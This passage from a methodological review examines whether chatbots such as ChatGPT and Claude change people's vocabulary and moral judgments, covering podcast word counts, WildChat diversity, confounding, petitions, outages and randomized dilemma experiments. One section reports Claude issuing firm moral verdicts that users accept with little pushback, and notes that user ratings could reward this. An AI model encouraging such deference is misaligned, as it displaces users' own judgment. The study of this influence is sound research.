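Of 34 words that earlier research had associated with AI, 20 occurred in the podcasts. For each of these, the researchers took the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency after 2022 to its frequency before, then averaged the results, giving more weight to words with more reliable counts. The average was 0.210, a rise of about 23%. For 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve", the average was 0.033, or about 3%, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two groups is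 nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Changes in frequency varied widely between words. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, and "strategically" rose by 88%. "Align" rose by 37%, but Anderson and colleagues suspect that this is partly because people now talk about aligning AI with human values. "Crucial" and "realm", both supposedly typical of AI, became significantly rarer. "Delve" rose by 47%, but the increase was not significant because the podcasts contained only about 30 uses before 2022 and 50 after.

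Although the two halves had equal numbers of episodes, Lex Fridman's podcast, which often covers AI, supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier half and 31% in the later one because its episodes got longer. Any word that Fridman and his guests use more than other podcasters would have become more common in the data even if no speaker had changed how they talk.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that people's word choices have moved moderately towards those of AI models, but they leave open whether the models caused this. Many of the words were already becoming more common before 2022. The midpoints of the two periods are about four years apart, so steady growth of 5.4% a year would produce the whole 23% rise even if nothing changed in 2022. In that case, AI models might have picked up words that were already spreading and perhaps helped them spread further.

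### Why the two conclusions differ

Yakura and colleagues describe their results as causal evidence that people are reproducing traits of ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues say that there is "no counterfactual", meaning that their data cannot show how people would have talked without AI. The findings are fairly compatible. "Boast" rose in both studies, and the 47% rise in "delve" that Anderson and colleagues could not distinguish from chance is substantial. The two teams differ in confidence mainly because their studies were designed differently.

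Yakura and colleagues counted words every month for four years before the release and built each word's control to follow that word's earlier trend. If "delve" was already rising by 5% a year, its control was too. Anderson and colleagues compared two blocks of time with a gap between them. Their synonyms help check whether podcasters had begun to use more formal verbs in general, but the researchers did not choose the synonyms to match the earlier trends of the AI-associated words.

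How the studies selected words also matters. Yakura and colleagues scored words by how ChatGPT edited existing texts, so later changes in speech could not affect the selection. Anderson and colleagues used a list that favours words that had become much more common in writing after ChatGPT's release. A word that was becoming more common in both writing and speech for an unrelated reason would have had a good chance of being included.

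The stronger design still leaves some doubt, because a synthetic control can match the past use of "delve" but fail to predict its later use. Words sometimes catch on quickly for no obvious reason. Anderson and colleagues compare the AI-associated words to "touch base" and "awesome", which spread rapidly in the 2000s. But it would be a large coincidence if several words that ChatGPT uses unusually often had caught on independently just after its release. Influence from ChatGPT is the most plausible explanation for the rise of these words in academic talks, although the study can't show how much of the rise came from people reading ChatGPT's sentences aloud.

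Anderson and colleagues report that the frequency of "delve" in biomedical abstracts fell from about 22 per million words in 2024 to 15 in early 2025, perhaps because people had come to associate the word with AI. Newer models also used it less, as the drop from 300 to 40 in the editing test shows, so part of the fall may reflect researchers using newer models to write their abstracts.

### Moral and political topics in ChatGPT conversations

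Qiu and colleagues came closer to studying moral judgments by examining what people wrote to ChatGPT. Their feedback model predicts that people's beliefs become more alike as an AI system learns those beliefs and repeats them back. They also simulated this process with 100 artificial people, all played by a small OpenAI model. These simulated people repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that had learned its views from them. On each of four topics taken from a Reddit debating forum, the simulated people's views ended up bunched near one end of the scale. But real people may respond to an authority differently from a language model playing a person.

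Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free website that gave access to ChatGPT. They analysed about 838,000 conversations with 167,062 users over a year. A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts, and an algorithm arranged these in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broad groups near the root. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

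They then measured how varied the users' concepts were. The measure takes two concepts at random and finds the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. If the whole tree has T concepts and this branch has B, then T/B is large when the two are closely related. With E for the average over all pairs,

diversity = (log T − log E[T/B]) / log T.

Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If every pair of concepts shares only the whole tree, T/B is 1 and diversity is 1. If every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, T/B is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5. If all the concepts are identical, diversity is 0.

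Qiu and colleagues looked for changes in diversity when the website switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They used a *regression kink design*, which looks for a sudden change in the slope of a line:

1. Mark the date when the website switched versions.
2. Fit one smooth curve to diversity before that date and another to diversity after it.
3. Compare the slopes of the two curves at the date itself.
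4. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

If diversity was falling by 0.001 per week before the switch and falls by 0.003 per week after it, the slope has changed by −0.002. Diversity doesn't jump on the day of the switch, but ten weeks later it is 0.02 lower than it would have been. The argument for treating this as an effect of the new version is that most other influences change gradually, so they would change the slope over months rather than on that date.

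Economists developed the method for cases such as unemployment benefits that rise with past earnings up to a cap. People who earned slightly less than the cap are much like those who earned slightly more, so if the relationship between earnings and an outcome changes slope suddenly at the cap, the benefits are probably the cause. The argument is weaker with dates in place of earnings, because other news can break on the day a model is released.

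The results differed between model versions and between ways of measuring diversity.

| Test | Main measure of diversity | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Fell | Mostly fell |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 | Rose | Mixed |
| Switch to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 | Slope turned down | Broadly the same |
| Switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 | Slope turned down | Mixed, mostly not significant |
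| Switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-4 | Slope turned down | Broadly the same |
| Same heavy users after more version switches | Fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) | Fell on all five, significantly on two |

The last row comes from an analysis of the most active 1% of users, meant to check whether the switches had merely coincided with a change in who was using the website. It controlled for user identity, language, date and other factors. Diversity was lower on all six measures after more version switches, but four of the six results could be due to chance.

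Qiu and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence. They say they have not ruled out every other explanation and are not certain why diversity dropped. They recommend experiments that assign people at random.

Even if the new versions did reduce diversity, that would not confirm the feedback loop. In the theory, diversity falls because the new version learned from people's recent messages. It could equally fall because the new version refused more political requests, so users gave up on some topics, or because it was better at one popular task.

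The study also measured which topics people raised, not what they thought about them. Users who argue for and against euthanasia contribute the same concept, so if everyone wrote about euthanasia, measured diversity would be low even if they disagreed bitterly. A fall in this measure therefore doesn't show that users' moral judgments were becoming more alike, let alone closer to the model's.

People may also behave differently for a while after they get a new model. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. People quickly settled into a few habitual ways of phrasing requests, but tried new ones again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If a new version also prompts people to explore new topics, diversity will rise at first and then fall as the novelty wears off, which could look like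 a downward kink. This is only a possibility, because Zhu and colleagues studied phrasing, not topics, and the users had chosen to change models. Qiu and colleagues also tried to guard against this problem by testing for lasting effects in the same users.

### Other reasons for a break

An apparent change at the time of a model's release can come from how researchers measure the data. Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, withdrew such a finding three months after publishing it. Liu had analyzed six million comments from two political forums and reported that conservatives began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release while progressives did not. The finding had held up under several standard methods, including one that matched conservative and progressive groups with similar writing styles.

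The computer measure of similarity gave higher scores to longer comments. Conservatives' comments in one forum shrank from an average of about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, so they appeared to be growing less alike. This apparent decline in similarity stopped when the comments stopped shrinking, which looked like a change at ChatGPT's release. When Liu compared only comments of similar length, the estimated jump among conservatives fell from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, which could easily be due to chance.

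Liu also tried more than two thousand other dates, before and after the release. On about 40% of them, the difference between conservatives and progressives changed by more than it did at ChatGPT's release. This test is more demanding than the one Yakura and colleagues ran on "delve" because it includes later dates. The only change that remained in the reanalysis was that left-wing and right-wing comments had become more similar between 2019 and 2022. A researcher who compared only 2019 with 2024 might have attributed this convergence to ChatGPT, even though it was complete before anyone could use ChatGPT.

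Another event may fall near the release. The US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, and the country held midterm elections three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Liu found that similarity in the forums varied with mentions of politicians and with who was posting. Using several release dates helps, because unrelated events are unlikely to accompany all of them. But someone who tests many releases and reports only those followed by a change will find apparent effects by chance.

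A change in who is speaking can look like a change of mind. The British politics website PoliticsHome counted 601 uses of "I rise to speak" in Parliament in 2025, compared with 131 in the first eight months of 2024 and 227 in the same months of 2023. A Labour MP regards the phrase as a sign that a colleague has used ChatGPT. That may be right, but ChatGPT was also available in 2023 and 2024, and the 2024 election interrupted that year's sittings and replaced about half of the House of Commons. New members may rely more on stock phrases, whether or not the phrases come from ChatGPT.

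If some of the speeches did come from ChatGPT, the members were reading its text aloud, much as a rater might paste in a chatbot's answer. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) estimates that by 2026 more than 15% of British parliamentary motions and 9% of Swedish ones contained at least one paragraph written by AI. The same problem affects conference talks. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that words typical of AI had become more common in the abstracts of machine-learning papers and in talks at the same conferences. A researcher who lets ChatGPT edit an abstract and then reads parts of it to an audience would add to both counts.

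Conversational podcasts only partly solve this problem, because hosts may read out advertisements and prepared questions. Anderson and colleagues say such passages make up only a small part of each episode, but could not filter them out automatically. The later half of their podcasts contained only 50 uses of "delve", so a few scripted ones would make a noticeable difference.

A release date may also be the wrong date to test. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* reports that a change of system shifted the scores from Mistral's chatbot. The change reached the tested account on 27 September 2026 and looked to users mainly like a renamed option. Mistral had been moving accounts to the new system in phases since 14 September, so different people got the new judgments on different days. Any effect on users would have been spread over weeks, and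 a researcher looking for a break on one date could easily have missed it.

### From words to moral judgments

If ChatGPT did change how people talk, then people can absorb something from a model without deciding to, and perhaps without ever using it. It doesn't follow that they absorb its moral judgments to the same degree. A person can start saying "delve" without changing anything else they do, and hardly anyone will object. A mother who decides that reading her daughter's messages is wrong may have to stop reading them and argue with her husband. But people ask chatbots about decisions like hers, and they almost never ask whether to say "delve". Influence on moral judgments could therefore be weaker or stronger than influence on words.

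Moral judgments are also harder to study than words because many events can change them. Anderson and colleagues note that sudden changes in vocabulary usually have an obvious source, as "Omicron" did, and it is hard to think of anything in late 2022, apart from ChatGPT, that would make people say "delve". But a court case, a scandal or a television series could easily change what parents think about privacy. A sudden change when a model is released is therefore weaker evidence of AI influence for a moral judgment than for a word.

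Surveys are usually too infrequent to detect a change in trend when a model is released. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people the same yes-or-no moral question once a year, five times up to the release and three times after it. Sampling error alone would give a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points a year on the change in trend. If chatbots sped up a shift in opinion from 1 point a year to 2, the surveys would probably miss it. Monthly surveys over the same period would reduce the margin to about 0.7 points a year.

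Other events can also change people's answers between annual surveys. Every May, Gallup asks Americans whether they consider abortion and various other behaviours morally acceptable. Between the surveys of May 2022 and May 2023, the Supreme Court issued its abortion ruling and OpenAI released ChatGPT. A change in Americans' answers about abortion over that year can't show which event caused it, although the ruling is the more obvious candidate.

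Researchers can also study what happens when a chatbot becomes unavailable. On 31 March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over data privacy concerns, which had nothing to do with Italians' moral views. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban to compare changes in the weekly activity of software developers in Italy with changes in France and Portugal. The effects of any event that affected all three countries equally would cancel out in this comparison, which is an advantage over studying a worldwide release.

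But the ban did not stop everyone from using ChatGPT. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output in Italy dropped only briefly, and concluded that users had found ways around the block. The ban also lasted only about four weeks. Losing ChatGPT may reduce a programmer's output the same day, but people whose moral views it has already changed don't return to their old views when they lose access. Comparing Italians' moral judgments before and during the ban would therefore reveal little, even if ChatGPT had changed many of them over the previous four months.

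## Comparing people who use AI more with people who use it less

When a chatbot is released, some parents start asking it for advice that week and others never do. Both groups hear about the same court rulings and watch the same television series, so changes in the non-users' views might show how the users' views would have changed without the chatbot.

The simplest comparison uses a single survey. Suppose 65% of parents who ask a chatbot about family problems agree with it that reading a teenager's messages is wrong, while only 50% of other parents think so. This 15-point gap doesn't show that the chatbot changed anyone's mind, because the parents chose for themselves whether to use it. The two groups already differed before then, and some of those differences affect their views on privacy.

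People may also pick a chatbot whose answers already match their views. Suppose half of parents think something is wrong and half think it is acceptable, while one chatbot usually answers "wrong" and another usually answers "acceptable". If parents chose a chatbot at random, half would agree with its usual answer. If they tried both and 70% settled on the one that matched their view, agreement would be 70% even though nobody had changed their mind.

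### Who asks a chatbot for moral advice

Zheng et al. surveyed 695 Americans in two rounds in 2025, asking how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot and how often they prayed and attended religious services. More religiously active people sought such advice more often. The correlation was 0.31 in the first round and 0.33 in the second, and the link remained after adjustment for age, education, income and politics.

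Religiously active people seem to consult chatbots more mainly because they seek more advice in general. They also consulted 13 other sources more often, none of them religious or AI. Analysed by itself, this habit accounted for 81% of the link in the first round and 66% in the second. A smaller part came from a greater readiness to regard chatbots as moral authorities. Because each person answered only once, the surveys can't show whether religious practice causes people to consult chatbots.

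If this pattern is general, comparing people who ask chatbots for moral advice with people who don't partly compares more religious people with less religious people. Those groups gave different answers to questions like assisted dying long before ChatGPT. It also compares people who take a lot of advice with people who take little. If those who take a lot of advice change their minds more often, the reason may be advice from a sister or a colleague rather than from a chatbot.

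Selection can also hide AI influence. Dillion and colleagues noted that most models fail to capture the views of highly religious Americans. If these Americans seek a chatbot's moral advice more often than other people do, frequent users may start out further from its answers. Suppose frequent users agree with the chatbot on 55% of questions at first, and everyone else on 65%. If the chatbot's influence raises frequent users' agreement to 65%, a survey taken afterward will find no difference between the groups.

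*God or the Machine* (2026) links higher religiosity to more negative attitudes towards AI among 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans. But someone can distrust AI in general and still ask it questions. A researcher can't assume that the same kinds of people choose to use AI for every purpose or in every country.

People who use a chatbot most for a given purpose may also be the hardest to influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) points out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that their attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. Comparing them with everyone else could make chatbots look less influential than they would be with a typical person.

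### Why similar people look like influenced people

Comparing users with non-users who have the same age, religion, education and starting views usually isn't enough to isolate AI's influence. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows why, using the case of friends, who tend to behave alike. Suppose Joey jumps off a bridge and then his friend Ian does too. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. Or they may both be thrill-seekers who became friends through a shared love of roller coasters and each jumped for the thrill. Or the bridge may have been collapsing under both of them.

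Manski's reflection problem concerned the average behaviour of a group, so one might hope that knowing exactly who is friends with whom, and who acted first, would settle the matter. It doesn't, for three reasons:

1. What Joey did yesterday is a clue to how much of a thrill-seeker Joey is.
2. Thrill-seekers befriend one another, so Joey's thrill-seeking is a clue to Ian's.
3. Ian's thrill-seeking affects what Ian does today.

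Joey's behaviour yesterday therefore helps to predict Ian's today, even if Joey has no influence on him. Adjusting for what each of them did earlier does not remove this association, and neither does adjusting for their known traits if those traits don't fully capture their thrill-seeking. Shalizi and Thomas call similarity and influence "generically confounded", meaning that researchers can't separate the two using this kind of data without strong extra assumptions.

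The same reasoning applies if we replace Joey with a chatbot and the friendship with a parent's decision to use it. Suppose 1,000 parents of twelve-year-old girls all say in 2024 that reading their daughters' messages is acceptable. Half of these parents care strongly about children's independence. As their daughters grow up, 60% of that half change their answer to "wrong" by 2026, compared with 20% of the others, and the chatbot influences none of these changes. The parents who care strongly about independence also like the chatbot better, so 70% of them use it, compared with 30% of the others.

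The users then consist of 350 independence-minded parents, of whom 210 switch, and 150 others, of whom 30 switch. So 48% of users switch, compared with 32% of non-users. Users have moved 16 points further towards the chatbot's answer than non-users who gave the same answer in 2024, even though the chatbot influenced nobody.

Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, describes the same problem with two students who become friends because injuries have forced them both to stop running. Both gain weight over the year, one sooner than the other, so the first student's weight gain appears to have caused the second's. Comparing their weights at the start of the year would not reveal the injuries.

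Shalizi and Thomas write that a researcher can solve this problem by measuring either whatever part of the hidden trait affects people's behaviour or whatever part affects their choice of friends. If someone had asked the parents in 2024 how much they cared about independence, comparing parents who gave similar answers would have shown that 60% of both users and non-users switched in one half, and 20% of both in the other. But it is hard for a researcher to know in advance what to ask.

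Another approach, credited to Elwert and Christakis, is to compare against a relationship that reflects the same similarity but involves no influence. For chatbots, the comparison group could be parents who signed up for the same reasons but are still on a waiting list. If active users agree with the chatbot's moral judgments more than the waiting parents do, the extra agreement is more likely to come from influence.

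Adjusting for people's traits can also remove real influence from the estimate. Shalizi and Thomas showed by simulation that imitation alone can make a lasting trait predict a choice it has no natural connection to. Suppose graduates were the first to use chatbots, picked up a view on privacy from them, and persuaded their friends, who were mostly graduates too. A degree would then predict the view, and a researcher who adjusted for education would mistake some of the AI influence for an effect of education.

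### Comparing changes

*Difference-in-differences* compares how much two groups changed, which removes any fixed difference between them. Suppose a developer's chatbot becomes available to some of its raters and not to others. Among raters with access, agreement with the frozen 2022 model rises from 70% to 80%. Among those without access, it rises from 70% to 77%. The second group's 7 points stand in for what would have happened to the first group anyway, so the method attributes the remaining 3 points to access:

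(80 − 70) − (77 − 70) = 3

The groups don't need to start at the same level, and a rise from 60% to 67% in the second group would give the same result. The effect of a court ruling that moved both groups by the same amount would also cancel out. But the method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without access to AI. Nobody can observe whether that is true, and the same four percentages could arise in quite different situations.

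| Situation | Agreement without any AI influence, with access / without | AI influence on raters with access | AI influence on raters without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal trends, no spillover | 77% / 77% | 3 points | None |
| Equal trends, with spillover | 74% / 74% | 6 points | 3 points |
| Unequal trends | 80% / 77% | None | None |

In the second row, raters without access have picked up some of the chatbot's judgments from friends and from articles it helped to write. This is called spillover, or interference in statistics. AI influence as defined here includes these indirect changes, so the true effect on raters with access is 6 points. The estimate of 3 points measures only the additional effect of having access oneself. If AI-written text becomes so common that both groups absorb its judgments equally, the estimate falls to zero no matter how large the influence is.

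Contact between raters also makes the estimate less precise. Ogburn shows that correlated outcomes provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the answers of 1,000 raters have a pairwise correlation of only 0.01, they provide as much information about the group's average as 91 independent answers. A researcher who treats all 1,000 as independent will be far too confident in a 3-point difference.

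In the third row, the raters who got access were already moving towards the model's answers at 2.5 points a year, and the others at 1.75. Over four years, that produces rises of 10 and 7 points without any effect from AI. Earlier surveys could reveal such a difference, which is why researchers check whether the two groups moved in parallel before access changed. Even if they did, something new may affect the groups differently afterwards. For example, a father may start consulting a chatbot because his daughter has just got a phone, and her having it may itself change his mind about reading messages.

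Using the same frozen model every year also matters when comparing users with non-users. Users supply more of the training data, so a 2026 model may fit their judgments better than non-users'. If agreement were measured with each year's newest model, a difference between the groups could appear just because newer models match users' judgments more closely, even if AI had changed no one's mind.

### A petition website

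Difference-in-differences is most convincing when access to AI changes for a reason unrelated to people's views. The petition website Change.org provided such a case in 2023, when it added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.5 million petitions to compare the changes in those three countries with the changes in Australia.

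The tool changed the petitions a lot. The median petition grew from 110 words to about 164 and required one and a half more years of schooling to read. Average similarity between petitions rose by 23%. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles, where "stop" and "let" had been the most popular. The researchers estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions in countries that had it.

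The petitions did no better with the public. The share that attracted a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, but the margin of error (−6.4 to 1.3) includes zero. The share that reached ten signatures did not improve either. Yet independent judges rated petitions written with access to the tool as better written and more persuasive. Corpus and colleagues suggest that the tool's drafts may lack local detail, that readers may suspect AI, or that people may make less effort to share a petition they hardly wrote.

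Before the launch, the style and success of petitions had followed similar trends in Australia and the other countries. Trends in the number of people writing petitions had differed, so the researchers didn't use difference-in-differences to study that number. They also had to assume that people in all four countries used outside tools such as ChatGPT to a similar degree. Their estimates therefore measure the effect of adding a built-in tool when people could already use other chatbots.

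None of this measures moral judgment. A woman who wants the council to repair a crossing may publish the tool's paragraph about accountability without changing her own view of it. Signatures come closer, since people sign what they support, but the number of signatures also depends on how many people see the petition.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) shows how much a text can change while its author's views stay the same. The researchers had language models edit 86 essays that people wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The edited versions differed substantially from both the original drafts and the writers' own revisions, and contained roughly twice as much positive and negative emotional language. Because the models made these edits years later, they could not have changed the 2021 writers' minds.

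### Bans and outages

Italy's ban on ChatGPT also changed people's access for an outside reason, and researchers have used it to study more than software developers. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, Gu and Spann (2025) compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with those in Germany and France. Their results suggest people wrote more reviews on desktop computers when ChatGPT was available, but Gu and Spann did not measure the opinions in the reviews. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used the ban to study share prices in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*.

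Outages are shorter but more numerous, and one study uses them to infer changes in opinion. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares 21 full ChatGPT outages during American stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Trading by small investors fell by 5.6% during outages, so some of them must have been using ChatGPT to trade. A single common pattern explained 20.8% of the variation in share-price movements within an industry at normal times and 14.1% during outages. Signs of disagreement about individual shares also increased during outages.

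He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike. But he infers those beliefs from trading and prices, and he can't connect any investor's questions to that investor's trades. An earlier study of outages, *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), also measured trading and prices.

None of these studies of bans and outages asked anyone for a moral judgment. An outage, like Italy's ban, would also be a poor test of lasting moral influence. But a developer could use outages to check whether raters consult a chatbot while they work. If raters consistently agree with the chatbot less when it is offline than during the same hours on other days, some of them are probably consulting it.

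### Looking for deference in conversations

Unlike group comparisons, records of conversations show what a chatbot told each person. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for users who let Claude make moral judgments for them, so that its values might override their own.

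One Claude model first filtered out conversations with no bearing on the question, and another graded the rest:

- **None:** Claude helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.
- **Mild:** users occasionally ask for its opinion but keep the final say.
- **Moderate:** users regularly treat it as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
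- **Severe:** users systematically hand over moral judgment, with statements like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

More than 95% of the model's grades on a test set were within one level of the grades people gave. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a grade of "moderate" counts as close enough to "severe".

The model graded 7,883 conversations as moderate or severe, about one in 190. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 were severe. Typically, users asked whether they or someone in their lives had behaved badly, Claude gave a firm verdict, such as calling a partner "toxic", and users accepted it, seldom pushing back.

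These grades measure the risk of influence. To find cases of actual influence, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs such as regret. In 0.018% of conversations, they found users who acted on Claude's suggestions against their own values, including some who sent messages Claude wrote and then said things like "it wasn't me". They found no such cases for value judgments, but warn that this doesn't mean there were none. Their method could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation.

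That criterion would miss most AI influence as defined here. A mother who adopts Claude's view of her sister and is still content with it years later has nothing to regret. Someone may also adopt a new view after a single balanced reply without deferring to the AI, and that conversation would get the lowest grade. A user who defers completely may hear only what he already thought, so his conversation would get a high grade even though the AI didn't influence him.

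In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. A developer who trains on these ratings could therefore reward firm verdicts about users' partners. These conversations also became more common in the feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. That rise may again reflect selection, since different people may have been sending feedback by the end.

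### What people say changed their minds

People are often wrong about the causes of their own judgments, so asking users whether a chatbot changed their minds may not reveal whether it did. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that position had affected their choice.

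A user may credit a chatbot with changing his mind when it only put his own half-formed thought into words. Another may forget that he ever thought otherwise and sincerely say that nothing changed. Suppose a chatbot changed the judgment of 100 users out of 1,000. If 40% of those 100 say it changed their judgment, and so do 20% of the other 900, then 220 people credit the chatbot and only 40 of them are right. The probability that the chatbot changed a given user's judgment therefore rises from 10% to about 18% if the user says it did, and falls to about 8% if the user says it didn't.

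People's impressions of a conversation can also be a poor guide to its effect. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), participants discussed one of 12 topics with different language models. The models shifted participants' beliefs in very similar ways, with no significant difference between models on any topic, but participants' appraisals of the conversations differed substantially from model to model. A researcher who used these appraisals to rank the models by influence would have been misled, although appraising a conversation is different from explaining a change of mind.

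A transcript is more useful when it contains a person's judgment before and after the AI's reply. If a father writes that he sees nothing wrong with reading the messages, and ten minutes later writes that he now thinks it would be a betrayal, little else could have changed his answer in that time. The transcript can't show whether he was only being agreeable, or whether he still thinks so the following week.

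## Experiments that assign people to a model

A transcript can't show what a parent would have thought without the chatbot, but an experiment can estimate this for a group of parents by choosing at random which of them talk to it. If researchers randomly assign half of 1,000 parents to use the chatbot, the two groups will be similar in age, religion and worries about their children, and also in traits the researchers didn't measure. Small chance differences will remain, but the researchers can calculate how large they are likely to be. If the groups' later judgments differ by much more than that, the chatbot is almost certainly the reason.

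### What the lottery rules out

A common cause can't produce such a difference. If a court rules during the experiment that teenagers have a right to private correspondence, both groups hear about it. Tracking can't produce it either, because the researcher chooses the model before the experiment and keeps it the same throughout. The model may have learned its view from people, but that doesn't affect the comparison. In the two equations for changes in judgment, u stands for every influence on people other than the model. Contact with the model is independent of u because a coin toss determines it.

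The result is especially clear when both groups talk to a model and the two models argue for opposite views. Imagine that half the parents in each group think it is wrong to read a teenager's messages. One group's chatbot argues that it is wrong, and the other's that it is acceptable. Meanwhile, a television series about a controlling father raises the share who say "wrong" by 8 percentage points in both groups. If the first group ends at 68% and the second at 48%, the series can't explain the 20-point gap, because it moved both groups by the same amount. The effects of practice with the questions and of thinking about the issue for ten minutes also cancel out. A wish to please the researcher may not cancel out, if people assume they are supposed to agree with what they just heard.

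To measure how much each chatbot moved its group, the researcher needs a third group that talks to no chatbot. Without one, a 20-point gap between the two groups could mean that each chatbot moved its group 10 points in opposite directions, or that one moved its group 20 points and the other had no effect.

### Trolley advice from the first ChatGPT

The first well-known experiment of this kind used opposite advice from a single model. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending on the wording of the question. A week later, the researchers showed Americans one of these answers, chosen at random, and asked them to judge a trolley dilemma. In the version where the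 choice was whether to push a stranger off a bridge, 63% approved after reading ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice, compared with 25% after reading its argument against. If these yes-or-no answers reflect an underlying willingness that follows a bell curve, the gap is about one standard deviation.

The experiment recruited 1,851 people, but Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 who could later say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this rule in advance, but it still weakens the random assignment, because the people who fail the check in one group may differ from those who fail it in the other. The results also cover only attentive readers, so the effect on everyone who saw an answer was probably smaller.

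80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. Like the shoppers with the identical stockings, they seem not to have noticed what influenced them.

The same team then tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible for its influence. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) had 1,269 people read either a full answer or only its recommendation. With the arguments, 70% approved of pushing the stranger if ChatGPT recommended it and 27% if it advised against. Without them, the figures were 77% and 23%. They suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that gets them out of it. By the time they wrote up the experiment, ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem,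 so its users no longer received the kind of advice the experiment had tested.

### A rule-based and a utilitarian chatbot

In both trolley experiments, people gave their judgments minutes after reading a text. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Pengzhao Lyu and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot, then tested them again two weeks later. They built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as the rule against harming innocent people, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges an act by its effect on everyone's well-being.

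The first study had three waves. In the first, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged all the dilemmas again on their own.

To score the answers, the researchers used a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other ten, the harmful act achieves too little to be worth it, so both count against it. If A is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when rules and consequences agree, and C is the share they reject when the two conflict, then

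utilitarian inclination U = A − C

rule-based inclination D = C / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects harm in nine of the first ten cases and five of the second ten has U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. The two scores are separate, so a person can become more sensitive to consequences without becoming less attached to rules.

The table shows how far apart the two chatbots' groups were, in standard deviations.

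| | Before the conversations | Right after them | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based inclination | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian inclination | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

A trend shared by all the groups could not have separated them like this. Each chatbot also raised only the inclination it was built to promote, so practice is an unlikely explanation for the changes within each group. Two weeks later, people had no chatbot to agree with, which makes politeness a less likely explanation too. But people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their verdict on a case without changing how they would judge a new one. About a fifth of the people recruited also dropped out before the third wave.

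Everyone in the first study talked to a chatbot, so it can't show how people would have judged the dilemmas without one. The second study, with 274 Americans, added a group that didn't use a chatbot, and found that both chatbots changed people's judgments. People who used the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than this group on rules and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. Those who used the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 higher on utilitarianism and about the same on rules.

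Lyu and colleagues also asked about 11 proposed policies on subjects such as abortion, vaccination and military service, which the chatbots were not built to discuss. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based inclination, and people with a stronger rule-based inclination were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The researchers found no similar effect through utilitarian inclination. The link between inclination and voting is weaker evidence than the main result because the study randomly assigned only the chatbots, and other things that make people attached to rules may also make them wary of new policies. All 11 policies were new, so the pattern looks more like general caution than a move to the political left or right.

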